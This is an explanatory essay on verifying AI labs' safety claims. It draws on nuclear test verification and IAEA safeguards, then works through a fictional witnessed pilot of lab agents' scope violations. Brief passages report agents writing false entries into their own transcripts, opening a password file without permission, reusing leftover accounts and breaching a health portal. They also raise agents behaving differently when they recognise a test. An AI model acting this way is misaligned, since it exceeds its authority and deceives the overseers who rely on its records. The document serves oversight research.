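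Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the main benefit was getting to know American nuclear physicists. Another Soviet participant said the two sides had built trust step by step, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Participants have reason to remember such a project fondly, but later cooperation between the weapons laboratories gives their accounts some support.

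The two governments agreed on the verification protocol in Washington on 1 June 1990. For tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, it allowed the visiting side to use the cable method, seismometers at three stations in the host country, or both. For tests above 35 kilotons, the visitors could inspect the site. The US Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September, and it entered into force on 11 December 1990.

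By then the Soviet Union had held its last nuclear test, on 24 October, so the Americans never used their new rights on a Soviet explosion.

### How nuclear safeguards work

In the Joint Verification Experiment, two countries measured a single quantity. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has the broader task of checking that countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons aren't diverting material from power stations and laboratories to make them.

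A country first declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it, and gives the agency information about their design. Each facility then keeps accounts of its material. Suppose a store starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 60 kg and sends out 40 kg. It should now hold 520 kg. If inspectors find 519 kg, they have to decide whether measurement error could explain the missing kilogram. The IAEA uses 8 kg as the approximate amount of plutonium from which someone might make a bomb.

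Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras. If a container's seal is broken, inspectors measure the contents again, although a broken seal doesn't prove theft. During inspections, they compare the accounts with the facility's records, count and weigh items, and send samples to the agency's laboratories.

This system failed in Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha and accounted for the declared material. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly at other sites and partly in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors didn't visit. Accounting for the declared material had revealed little of this work, and the inspectors learned its scale only after Iraq lost the war and the UN Security Council gave them much wider powers.

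The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. Countries that accept it must declare much more, including uranium mines, certain research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, often with 24 hours' notice, and take dust samples that may reveal undeclared work. The host can cover sensitive equipment, as long as the inspectors can still answer their question. The protocol is voluntary, but most countries have accepted it.

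If something is wrong, the agency's director general reports to its Board of Governors, which represents 35 countries. The board can find that a country has broken its agreement and refer the case to the Security Council. The IAEA can't impose sanctions itself.

Inspectors can expose a false declaration even when the host country is uncooperative, as they did in North Korea. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. IAEA inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste and found that the two didn't match, which suggested that there had been several operations and that some plutonium was undeclared. The agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and the agency's board referred the case to the Security Council in April 1993. Despite the inspectors' findings, North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in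 2006.

Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" would subject the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for AI, to a kind of inspection that neither has ever accepted. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises both, along with Russia, Britain and France, as nuclear-weapon states, which don't have to accept full safeguards. These five states let the IAEA inspect only facilities that they offer.

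### International bodies on AI in late 2026

No international body has comparable powers over AI. The closest is a network of government testing institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 with ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, but not China.

In the network's first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1, a Meta model whose weights anyone could download. Later exercises compared models' behaviour in different languages and tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking. Their main purpose was to learn how to make tests comparable between countries. That is useful preparation for an international witness, because institutes that score the same transcript differently can't easily confirm each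 other's results. But the network has no right to enter a lab or see an unreleased model. Its members depend on their own agreements with developers, as AISI and CAISI do.

The UN has a scientific panel on AI with 40 members from different regions and disciplines. It reviews evidence about AI in general and doesn't investigate individual companies. The panel published its first assessment on 1 July 2026, just before governments met in Geneva for a UN dialogue on AI. Rebecca Finlay, who runs the nonprofit Partnership on AI and helped lead a session there, suggests connecting the panel with the network of institutes so the two can agree on what to measure (*AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, 2026).

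In September 2026 President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the White House did not specify which incidents would count or what information the two sides would share. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Such an exchange would give each country much less access than watching the other's tests.

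| Body | May it enter a lab? | May it see an unreleased model? | May it issue a finding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of government institutes | No | Only through members' agreements with developers | Members can publish joint results, which bind nobody |
| UN scientific panel | No | No | It publishes general assessments, not verdicts on companies |
| US–China dialogue | No | No | No; the governments can warn each other |

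Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, points out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that even the warning channel would require each government to make its large AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. That is realistic, since Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal.

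Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but the United States had not yet published an account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared. Days earlier, Washington had moved to further restrict China's access to AI technology.

### Four jobs for an international body

Some people want a body with much more power. Sam Altman and two OpenAI colleagues suggested in 2023 that the most advanced AI projects would eventually need something like the IAEA, with authority to inspect systems and require audits. In October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, proposed an international body with a narrower role. It would set standards for containing AI systems capable of hacking and keep a registry of serious security incidents,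 according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). A few days earlier, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems.

An international body could start by observing national tests. If CAISI tested an American model, for example, foreign scientists could read the plan beforehand, watch the run and receive the agreed scores. This is closest to what happened in Nevada, and two governments could arrange it without creating a new organisation. But the host would choose the model and probably the test, so the observers could vouch only for what they were shown.

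As an accreditor, the body would instead check the evaluators, setting standards of competence and independence and withdrawing approval from any that broke them. It would never need to see a model, so governments would have little reason to fear for their secrets. Similarly, the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well governments supervise their airlines and aircraft makers. An accreditor could help a regulator in Brussels trust an evaluator in Singapore, but it couldn't get that evaluator into an AI lab.

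A keeper of sealed records would hold copies of test logs and open them only under agreed conditions, such as after a serious accident. This would stop a lab from rewriting its records once it knew what had gone wrong. The copies wouldn't help if the lab had deposited false or incomplete logs, and a single store of every lab's secrets would attract thieves. The keeper could instead hold only digital fingerprints, short codes that change if anyone alters the logs, but then the lab might lose or delete the originals.

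An inspector would have the right to enter labs and look for undeclared things. Only this role could deal with a case like Iraq's. It is also the hardest to negotiate, because countries would have to agree on what to declare, which sites to open and what happens after a refusal. Observers and sealed records are more realistic first steps for the United States and China. Neither would require a treaty at first, and both would give the two governments experience they would need for inspections.

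### Secrets, expertise, hidden copies and national interest

The most obvious objection is secrecy, since a foreign witness might learn how a company trains its models or find a weakness that the witness's government could exploit. The experience with CORRTEX suggests that limiting visitors to the data they need for one agreed question would partly address this. A lab could run the visitors' test on its own machines and release only the scores and a few approved transcripts.

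Witnessing a test is harder with AI than with a bomb, because no single number describes a model's safety. The visitors may also have secrets to protect. If American officials brought a classified test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons to a Chinese lab, the lab could record the questions. For such subjects, each government may have to test its own country's models and let foreigners watch only less sensitive tests, such as checking whether a monitor catches an action the testers planted.

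Unequal expertise is another problem. American and Soviet weapons scientists had roughly equal expertise, but few countries have anyone who can evaluate the most advanced AI models. An inspectorate that recruited mainly from those few would look like a club of the leading powers. The IAEA partly solved this by training inspectors from many countries and running its own laboratories. The network's joint tests could serve the same purpose for AI, though salaries at AI companies will make it hard for the network to keep the people it trains.

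The United States and China aren't quite equals either. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The country behind could learn more from a visit than the leader could, so Washington may suspect that China wants access mainly to copy American methods. Starting with released models, which both sides can already study, would reduce that worry.

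A company can copy a model within hours without changing the original, so inspectors can't detect a missing copy by weighing what remains, as they can with plutonium. Witnesses to a test can still use a digital fingerprint to confirm that the lab tested the same file it later released, but the fingerprint can't rule out that the lab has another, more dangerous model.

Proposals for finding hidden models usually focus on computer chips instead. Training a leading model takes a very large number of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, both of which are hard to hide. Inspectors could count the chips in declared data centres, and governments could watch from outside for undeclared ones, much as seismometers are used to detect unannounced explosions. But running a finished model takes far less computing than training it, so a stolen or secretly copied model would be much harder to find.

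Governments may also protect their own companies. Trump and Xi both regard AI as a source of national power, and neither is likely to welcome a report that embarrasses one of his country's leading companies. An international board of governments could delay such a report or tone it down, and the United States and China can each veto action by the Security Council.

Using a rival as the witness solves part of this problem, because Soviet scientists had no wish to flatter the American weapons programme. But a rival may not be impartial. The United States spent most of the 1980s accusing the Soviet Union on weak evidence, and in 1988 both governments overlooked an awkward reading because they wanted an agreement. Including scientists from a third country and letting every team publish its own result would help. In Nevada, the public would then have had the American and Soviet estimates side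 by side, with the likely error in each, instead of relying on newspaper reports.

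## A witnessed safety pilot worked through with numbers

The Soviet scientists who visited Nevada had to measure only one explosion, but a witness at an AI lab may need tens of thousands of observations to judge how often a rare event happens. In this fictional example, a lab claims that its internal AI agents act outside their authorised scope in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. It wants to connect the agents to more of its systems and agrees to first run a five-week pilot with outsiders present.

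| Stage | What the lab does | What outsiders do | Type of point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and pass mark | Proposes definitions and a pass mark | The witness signs them or refuses | Hold |
| Sealing | Freezes the agents and the protocol | The witness records a fingerprint of each | Hold |
| Run | Gives the agents 50,000 ordinary tasks | The witness visits, sometimes unannounced | Witness |
| Sampling | Hands over the records requested | The witness picks records at random and checks them | Witness |
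| Scoring | Has reviewers search the records for violations | An evaluator plants known violations to test the reviewers | Witness |
| Report | Writes up the result | The witness compares it with the records and the list of runs | Review |
| Decision | Asks to widen the agents' access | The witness signs only if the result meets the pass mark | Hold |

### Fixing the claim and the pass mark

The claim is too vague to test until the lab and the witness agree on definitions of "task" and "violation". They could define a task as everything an agent does between receiving an assignment and reporting back, and list the systems, files and actions that each kind of assignment allows. An attempt that a safeguard blocks should still count as a violation, because the claim is about what the agents do, not how well the safeguards work.

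They also have to decide which tasks to include. Suppose 5% of the tasks involve administering the lab's network, and the agents break the rules in 1 in 1,000 of those and never in the rest. The overall rate is then 1 in 20,000, so the claim is true. But the rate on network tasks, where a violation could do the most damage, is ten times the limit. A separate pass mark for those tasks would deal with this.

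No pilot can show that agents never break the rules. The North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO) warns plant inspectors that sampling can't prove a pest is absent. Sampling can only show, with a known degree of confidence, that infestation is below a certain level.

The lab therefore needs enough tasks that a clean result would be unlikely if the claim were false. If the agents break the rules at a true rate p, the chance of no violation in n independent tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the number of tasks:

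(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3/p

For a rate of 1 in 10,000, n is about 30,000. By the same formula, the 95% upper bound on the true rate after n clean tasks is about 3/n.

This assumes the reviewers notice every violation. If they catch only 60%, the observed violation rate is 0.6 times the true rate, and the lab needs about 50,000 clean tasks.

The evaluator can plant known violations in the records to measure what share the reviewers catch. If the reviewers find 120 out of 200, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 53% to 67%, and at the lower end the pilot would need about 57,000 tasks. If they found the same share of 2,000 planted violations, the range would narrow to roughly 58–62%. The planted violations also have to be about as hard to spot as real ones, which nobody can be sure of.

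A pass mark of zero violations is hard for even a good lab to meet. Manufacturers and their customers face a similar problem when they test a sample of goods. According to *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a chapter in an online statistics book, they agree beforehand on the sample size and the largest number of faulty items they will accept. The table applies this method to the pilot, assuming reviewers catch 60% of violations.

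| Tasks | Violations allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 80,000 | 1 | 5% | 31% | 92% |
| 105,000 | 2 | 5% | 39% | 97% |

With 50,000 tasks, a lab whose agents are ten times better than it claims would still fail about a quarter of the time. A larger pilot would reduce that failure rate without making it easier for a bad lab to pass, but the fictional lab chooses 50,000 because reading the records is expensive.

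### Sealing the protocol

Before the run, the lab makes a cryptographic commitment to the protocol by publishing a digital fingerprint of the file. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the fingerprint. If the file is short, the lab should add random text first, so that outsiders can't guess the contents and check their guess against the fingerprint.

The lab shows the protocol itself only to the witness and the evaluator until the pilot ends, so its staff can't prepare the agents for it. If the lab later produces a version with an easier pass mark, its fingerprint won't match the original's.

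The lab also takes fingerprints of the model's weights and of the software that gives the agents their tools. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how to compare such fingerprints at training, testing and deployment to confirm that the model is the same throughout. The paper describes this method as close to ready for use, though it is unclear whether today's AI chips are secure enough. According to the paper, a developer's unverified test results provide "very little confidence" on their own.

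### Running the pilot and sampling the records

The agents complete 10,000 tasks a week, while a system they can't alter records what they do. At the end of each week, the lab sends the witness a single fingerprint that covers all the records. The witness picks a random sample only after receiving the fingerprint, because if the lab knew the sample in advance, it could alter the other records without being caught.

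The witness compares the sampled records with another source, such as network traffic logs. Avenhaus and Canty note in a chapter on verification that an inspector usually has to rely on a sample because of limited time or the terms of the agreement.

Suppose someone has altered D of N records and the witness checks n of them. Each altered record escapes with a probability of about 1 − n/N, so all of them escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^D. If the witness accepts a probability β of missing them all, the sample size is:

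n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/D))

The IAEA has a similar aim when it checks a country's nuclear material. Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the agency wants to find at least one false item if enough are false to hide a significant quantity of material. For one week of the pilot, with β at 5%, the formula gives the following sample sizes.

| Altered records among 10,000 | Records the witness must check |
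|---|---|
| 100 | 295 |
| 10 | About 2,590 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

The witness can find widespread tampering with little work, but this lab could turn a failure into a pass by altering very few records. If the agents break the rules in 1 in 10,000 tasks, the whole pilot should contain about five violations, and the reviewers should notice about three. If the lab altered those three records, the witness would have to check about 31,600 of the 50,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

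Fingerprints are a much better defence here. If the recording system takes a fingerprint of each record as soon as the task ends and sends it to the witness, a computer can later check all 50,000 records for changes. But fingerprints can't detect a record that was false from the start. At OpenAI, investigators found false entries that agents had written into their own transcripts. The witness still needs the random sample to look for such errors.

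### Scoring

One person would need about two working years to read the 50,000 records at five minutes each, and many agent transcripts take longer than that to read. The lab would probably have an AI model read everything and people check what it flags. The 60% catch rate then applies to the model and the people combined, so the evaluator has to plant violations in the records before the model reads them.

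Suppose in the fourth week the reviewers find an agent that opened a password file without permission. The security team argues that the agent's instructions were ambiguous and wants to drop the task. Under the protocol, the decision goes to an outside adjudicator, who receives the case mixed with several planted ones and doesn't know which is real. The adjudicator rules that opening the file was a violation, and the pilot fails.

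The lab's claim could still be true. One violation among 50,000 tasks, with a 60% catch rate, suggests a true rate of about 1 in 30,000. But the 95% upper bound is about 1 in 6,300, so the lab has not shown that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

The lab might ask to run 30,000 more tasks and pass if those produce no violations, arguing that the plan for 80,000 tasks would have allowed one. But the lab already had a chance to pass after 50,000 tasks. A second chance would let agents with a true violation rate of 1 in 10,000 pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. The witness should refuse unless the protocol allowed for an extension and adjusted the numbers accordingly.

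### Counting every run

A lab could also run a smaller pilot several times. Suppose its agents break the rules in 2 in 10,000 tasks, twice the limit, and it tests only 10,000 tasks at a time. The reviewers would find no violations in about 30% of such pilots. If the lab ran five, it would have an 83% chance of at least one clean result:

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

Developers have done something similar with public rankings. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that one leading lab tested 27 private versions of a model on the Chatbot Arena ranking and published the best.

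The lab would gain less from repeating the full pilot. With 50,000 tasks, agents at twice the limit would pass about 0.25% of the time. Agents exactly at the limit would pass 5% of the time, but over 27 attempts they would have a 75% chance of passing at least once.

The witness therefore needs a list of every run, including abandoned ones and rehearsals. The lab can register each run before it starts, as drug companies register trials, and number the runs in sequence so that gaps are visible. The witness can also compare the list with the lab's records of computing use. This check is far from complete, because a small rehearsal would be easy to hide among a large lab's ordinary work.

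### Reporting and deciding

The lab's report gives the number of tasks, the violations found, the reviewers' catch rate, the upper bound and the list of runs. The protocol should list these as items the lab can't redact, since Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The lab could still redact the name of the password file.

Because the pilot failed, the witness refuses to sign and the agents keep their existing access. The lab can fix the problem, freeze the new version and register another full run.

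If the pilot had passed, the lab would still have had to decide whether the risk was acceptable. A lab whose agents do a million tasks a month could meet the claim and still have almost 100 violations a month. That might be tolerable if the agents can only edit test files, but probably not if they can change the safeguards on other models.

### Testing a model inside secure hardware

Hardware could eventually do some of the witness's work. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software it is running, using a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The lab and the evaluator can both check this fingerprint before sending anything. The lab then loads its model and the evaluator loads its questions, and neither sees the other's data.

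In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a system in which the enclave signs the test result together with fingerprints of the model, the test code and the questions, and publishes them in a public log. A user could later confirm that a reply came from the tested model. They tried the system on a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

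The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on the same kind of processor without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics processor (GPU). Schnabl and colleagues state in their summary that the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as the GPU, but that is the ratio for the processor without an enclave, and the enclave's ratio is about 48. If each task in the fictional pilot used 100,000 tokens, the whole pilot would cost about $290,000, even with a model this small. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to about five times with GPUs that support enclaves.

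Trask and colleagues used such a GPU in 2026 to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a Google model whose weights are secret. The evaluation institute AVERI supplied private questions from a safety benchmark, and Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own questions. An earlier trial with AISI and Anthropic used GPT-2, a much older model, and a sample of five rows of data. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%, but they took this figure from an article by Nvidia, which makes the GPU, and did not measure it themselves. They found that legal agreements and code review were a greater obstacle than computing.

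An enclave protects its users if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't collude against them. In this trial Google was both the cloud provider and the owner of the model, and its services signed and verified the report on the enclave's software. AVERI accepted the arrangement knowing that it could not inspect some of the code that ran the model. Outsiders also could not rebuild part of the operating system to check it. The trial shows that the method can work with a commercial model, but the evaluators still had to trust Google to some extent.

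The fictional pilot would be harder to put in an enclave. An enclave protects secrets partly by blocking messages to the outside, but the pilot's agents need to use the lab's ordinary systems for five weeks. Large models also need many connected GPUs, but Trask and colleagues used only one.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes secure devices that could also prove that a lab ran automated tests at regular intervals during training. This would help with the list of runs, at least on machines that have one.

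### Proving which model produced an output

A dishonest lab could also run some of the pilot's tasks on a better-behaved model than the one it plans to use. Researchers have developed several ways to detect this.

The strictest option is a mathematical proof that a particular model, identified by a fingerprint of its weights, produced a particular reply. A "zero-knowledge" proof does this without revealing the weights. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, write that full proofs typically take at least 1,000 times as much computing as the original calculation. Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026), in *zkComposer*, found that GPT-2 processed 64 tokens in less than a tenth of a second, but proving the result took 147.7 seconds. They made proving up to 6.84 times faster by dividing the proof into parts and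 working on them in parallel.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports much lower costs for a larger model. Proving a 4,096-token exchange with Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, took one GPU 92.5 seconds and cost 6.4 cents. But a lab would have to run a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, and that version's most likely next token matched the standard version's only 86.3% of the time.

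Sable's proofs also leak information about the weights, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model. At 100,000 tokens per task, proving the whole pilot would take about 1.2 million proofs. A large lab could afford the cost of roughly $78,000, but the pilot would produce about 60 times as many proofs as it takes to reveal the weights.

Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that does hide the weights. It has proved outputs from a version of Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters but uses 16 billion for each token. By default, each proof covers a single token, and the system can't detect whether someone has cut a reply short, so a lab could remove the end of a transcript where an agent had broken the rules.

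Anchuri and colleagues save time by checking only part of the calculation. The lab commits to all the model's internal values, and the verifier recalculates a few along a random path from the output back to the input. The check takes milliseconds, but it gives weaker assurance and reveals some information about the model.

The witness could also repeat some of the work. GPUs often give slightly different answers to the same question because rounding depends on the order of the calculations. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that a verifier can usually reproduce an output exactly if the lab records its hardware, its software and how many requests the model handled at once. *DiFR* (2025) instead allows for small differences and compares the reply with a trusted run that uses the same random seed (the number that determines the model's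 random choices). It could detect almost perfectly, within 300 tokens, that a provider had used a heavily compressed model.

| Method | Model tested | Cost to the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Full proof (Sanjaya and colleagues) | GPT-2 | About 1,560 times the original computing time, before the speed-up |
| Full proof (Solberg) | Qwen2.5-32B | 41 to 50 times the original computing time |
| Partial check (Anchuri and colleagues) | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Milliseconds |
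| Exact repetition (Cankaya) | Qwen 3, 4 billion parameters, for the full simulation | Extra record-keeping |

Rerunning a random sample of the tasks seems the most practical choice for the pilot. If the lab had used another model in 1% of the tasks, rerunning 300 chosen at random would reveal the substitution about 95% of the time. The verifier would need the model's weights to do this, but could work on the lab's premises.

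Companies have made little use of these methods in their products. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) surveyed Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in September and found that none signed evaluation results cryptographically. Ansari expected enclaves to be practical within two or three years but thought zero-knowledge proofs needed more research. The November results from Solberg and Anthropic suggest that this view of proofs was somewhat pessimistic, though Ansari was also asking whether the methods would work against someone determined to cheat.

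Even a perfect proof can't show that the lab chose the right test. An enclave would sign the results of trivial and hard tests alike. These methods also cover only the runs that the lab puts through them, so the witness would still have to look for other runs.

### What the arithmetic assumes

The figure of 50,000 tasks assumes that a violation in one task doesn't make a violation in another more likely. But agents that share instructions, tools or a message board may all make the same mistake. In AISI's July incident, later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

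Suppose the tasks come in groups of 50 that share a setup, and the agents in a group either all break the rules or all follow them. The pilot then has only 1,000 independent observations. The reviewers would almost certainly notice a bad group, since they would have 50 chances to catch it, but a clean result would show only that the rate of rule-breaking was below about 1 in 330. Spreading the tasks across more setups would help more than adding tasks to the same ones.

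The arithmetic also holds only if the agents and their work stay the same after the pilot. A new version of the model needs a new test. At a million tasks a month, the lab would have 50,000 new records in a day and a half, but reading them would take much longer.

Finally, the agents must behave the same whether or not they recognise that someone is testing them. The lab could keep the pilot's recording and review in place permanently, so that the agents' working conditions stay the same. If it removes them once the witness has signed, the result may no longer apply.
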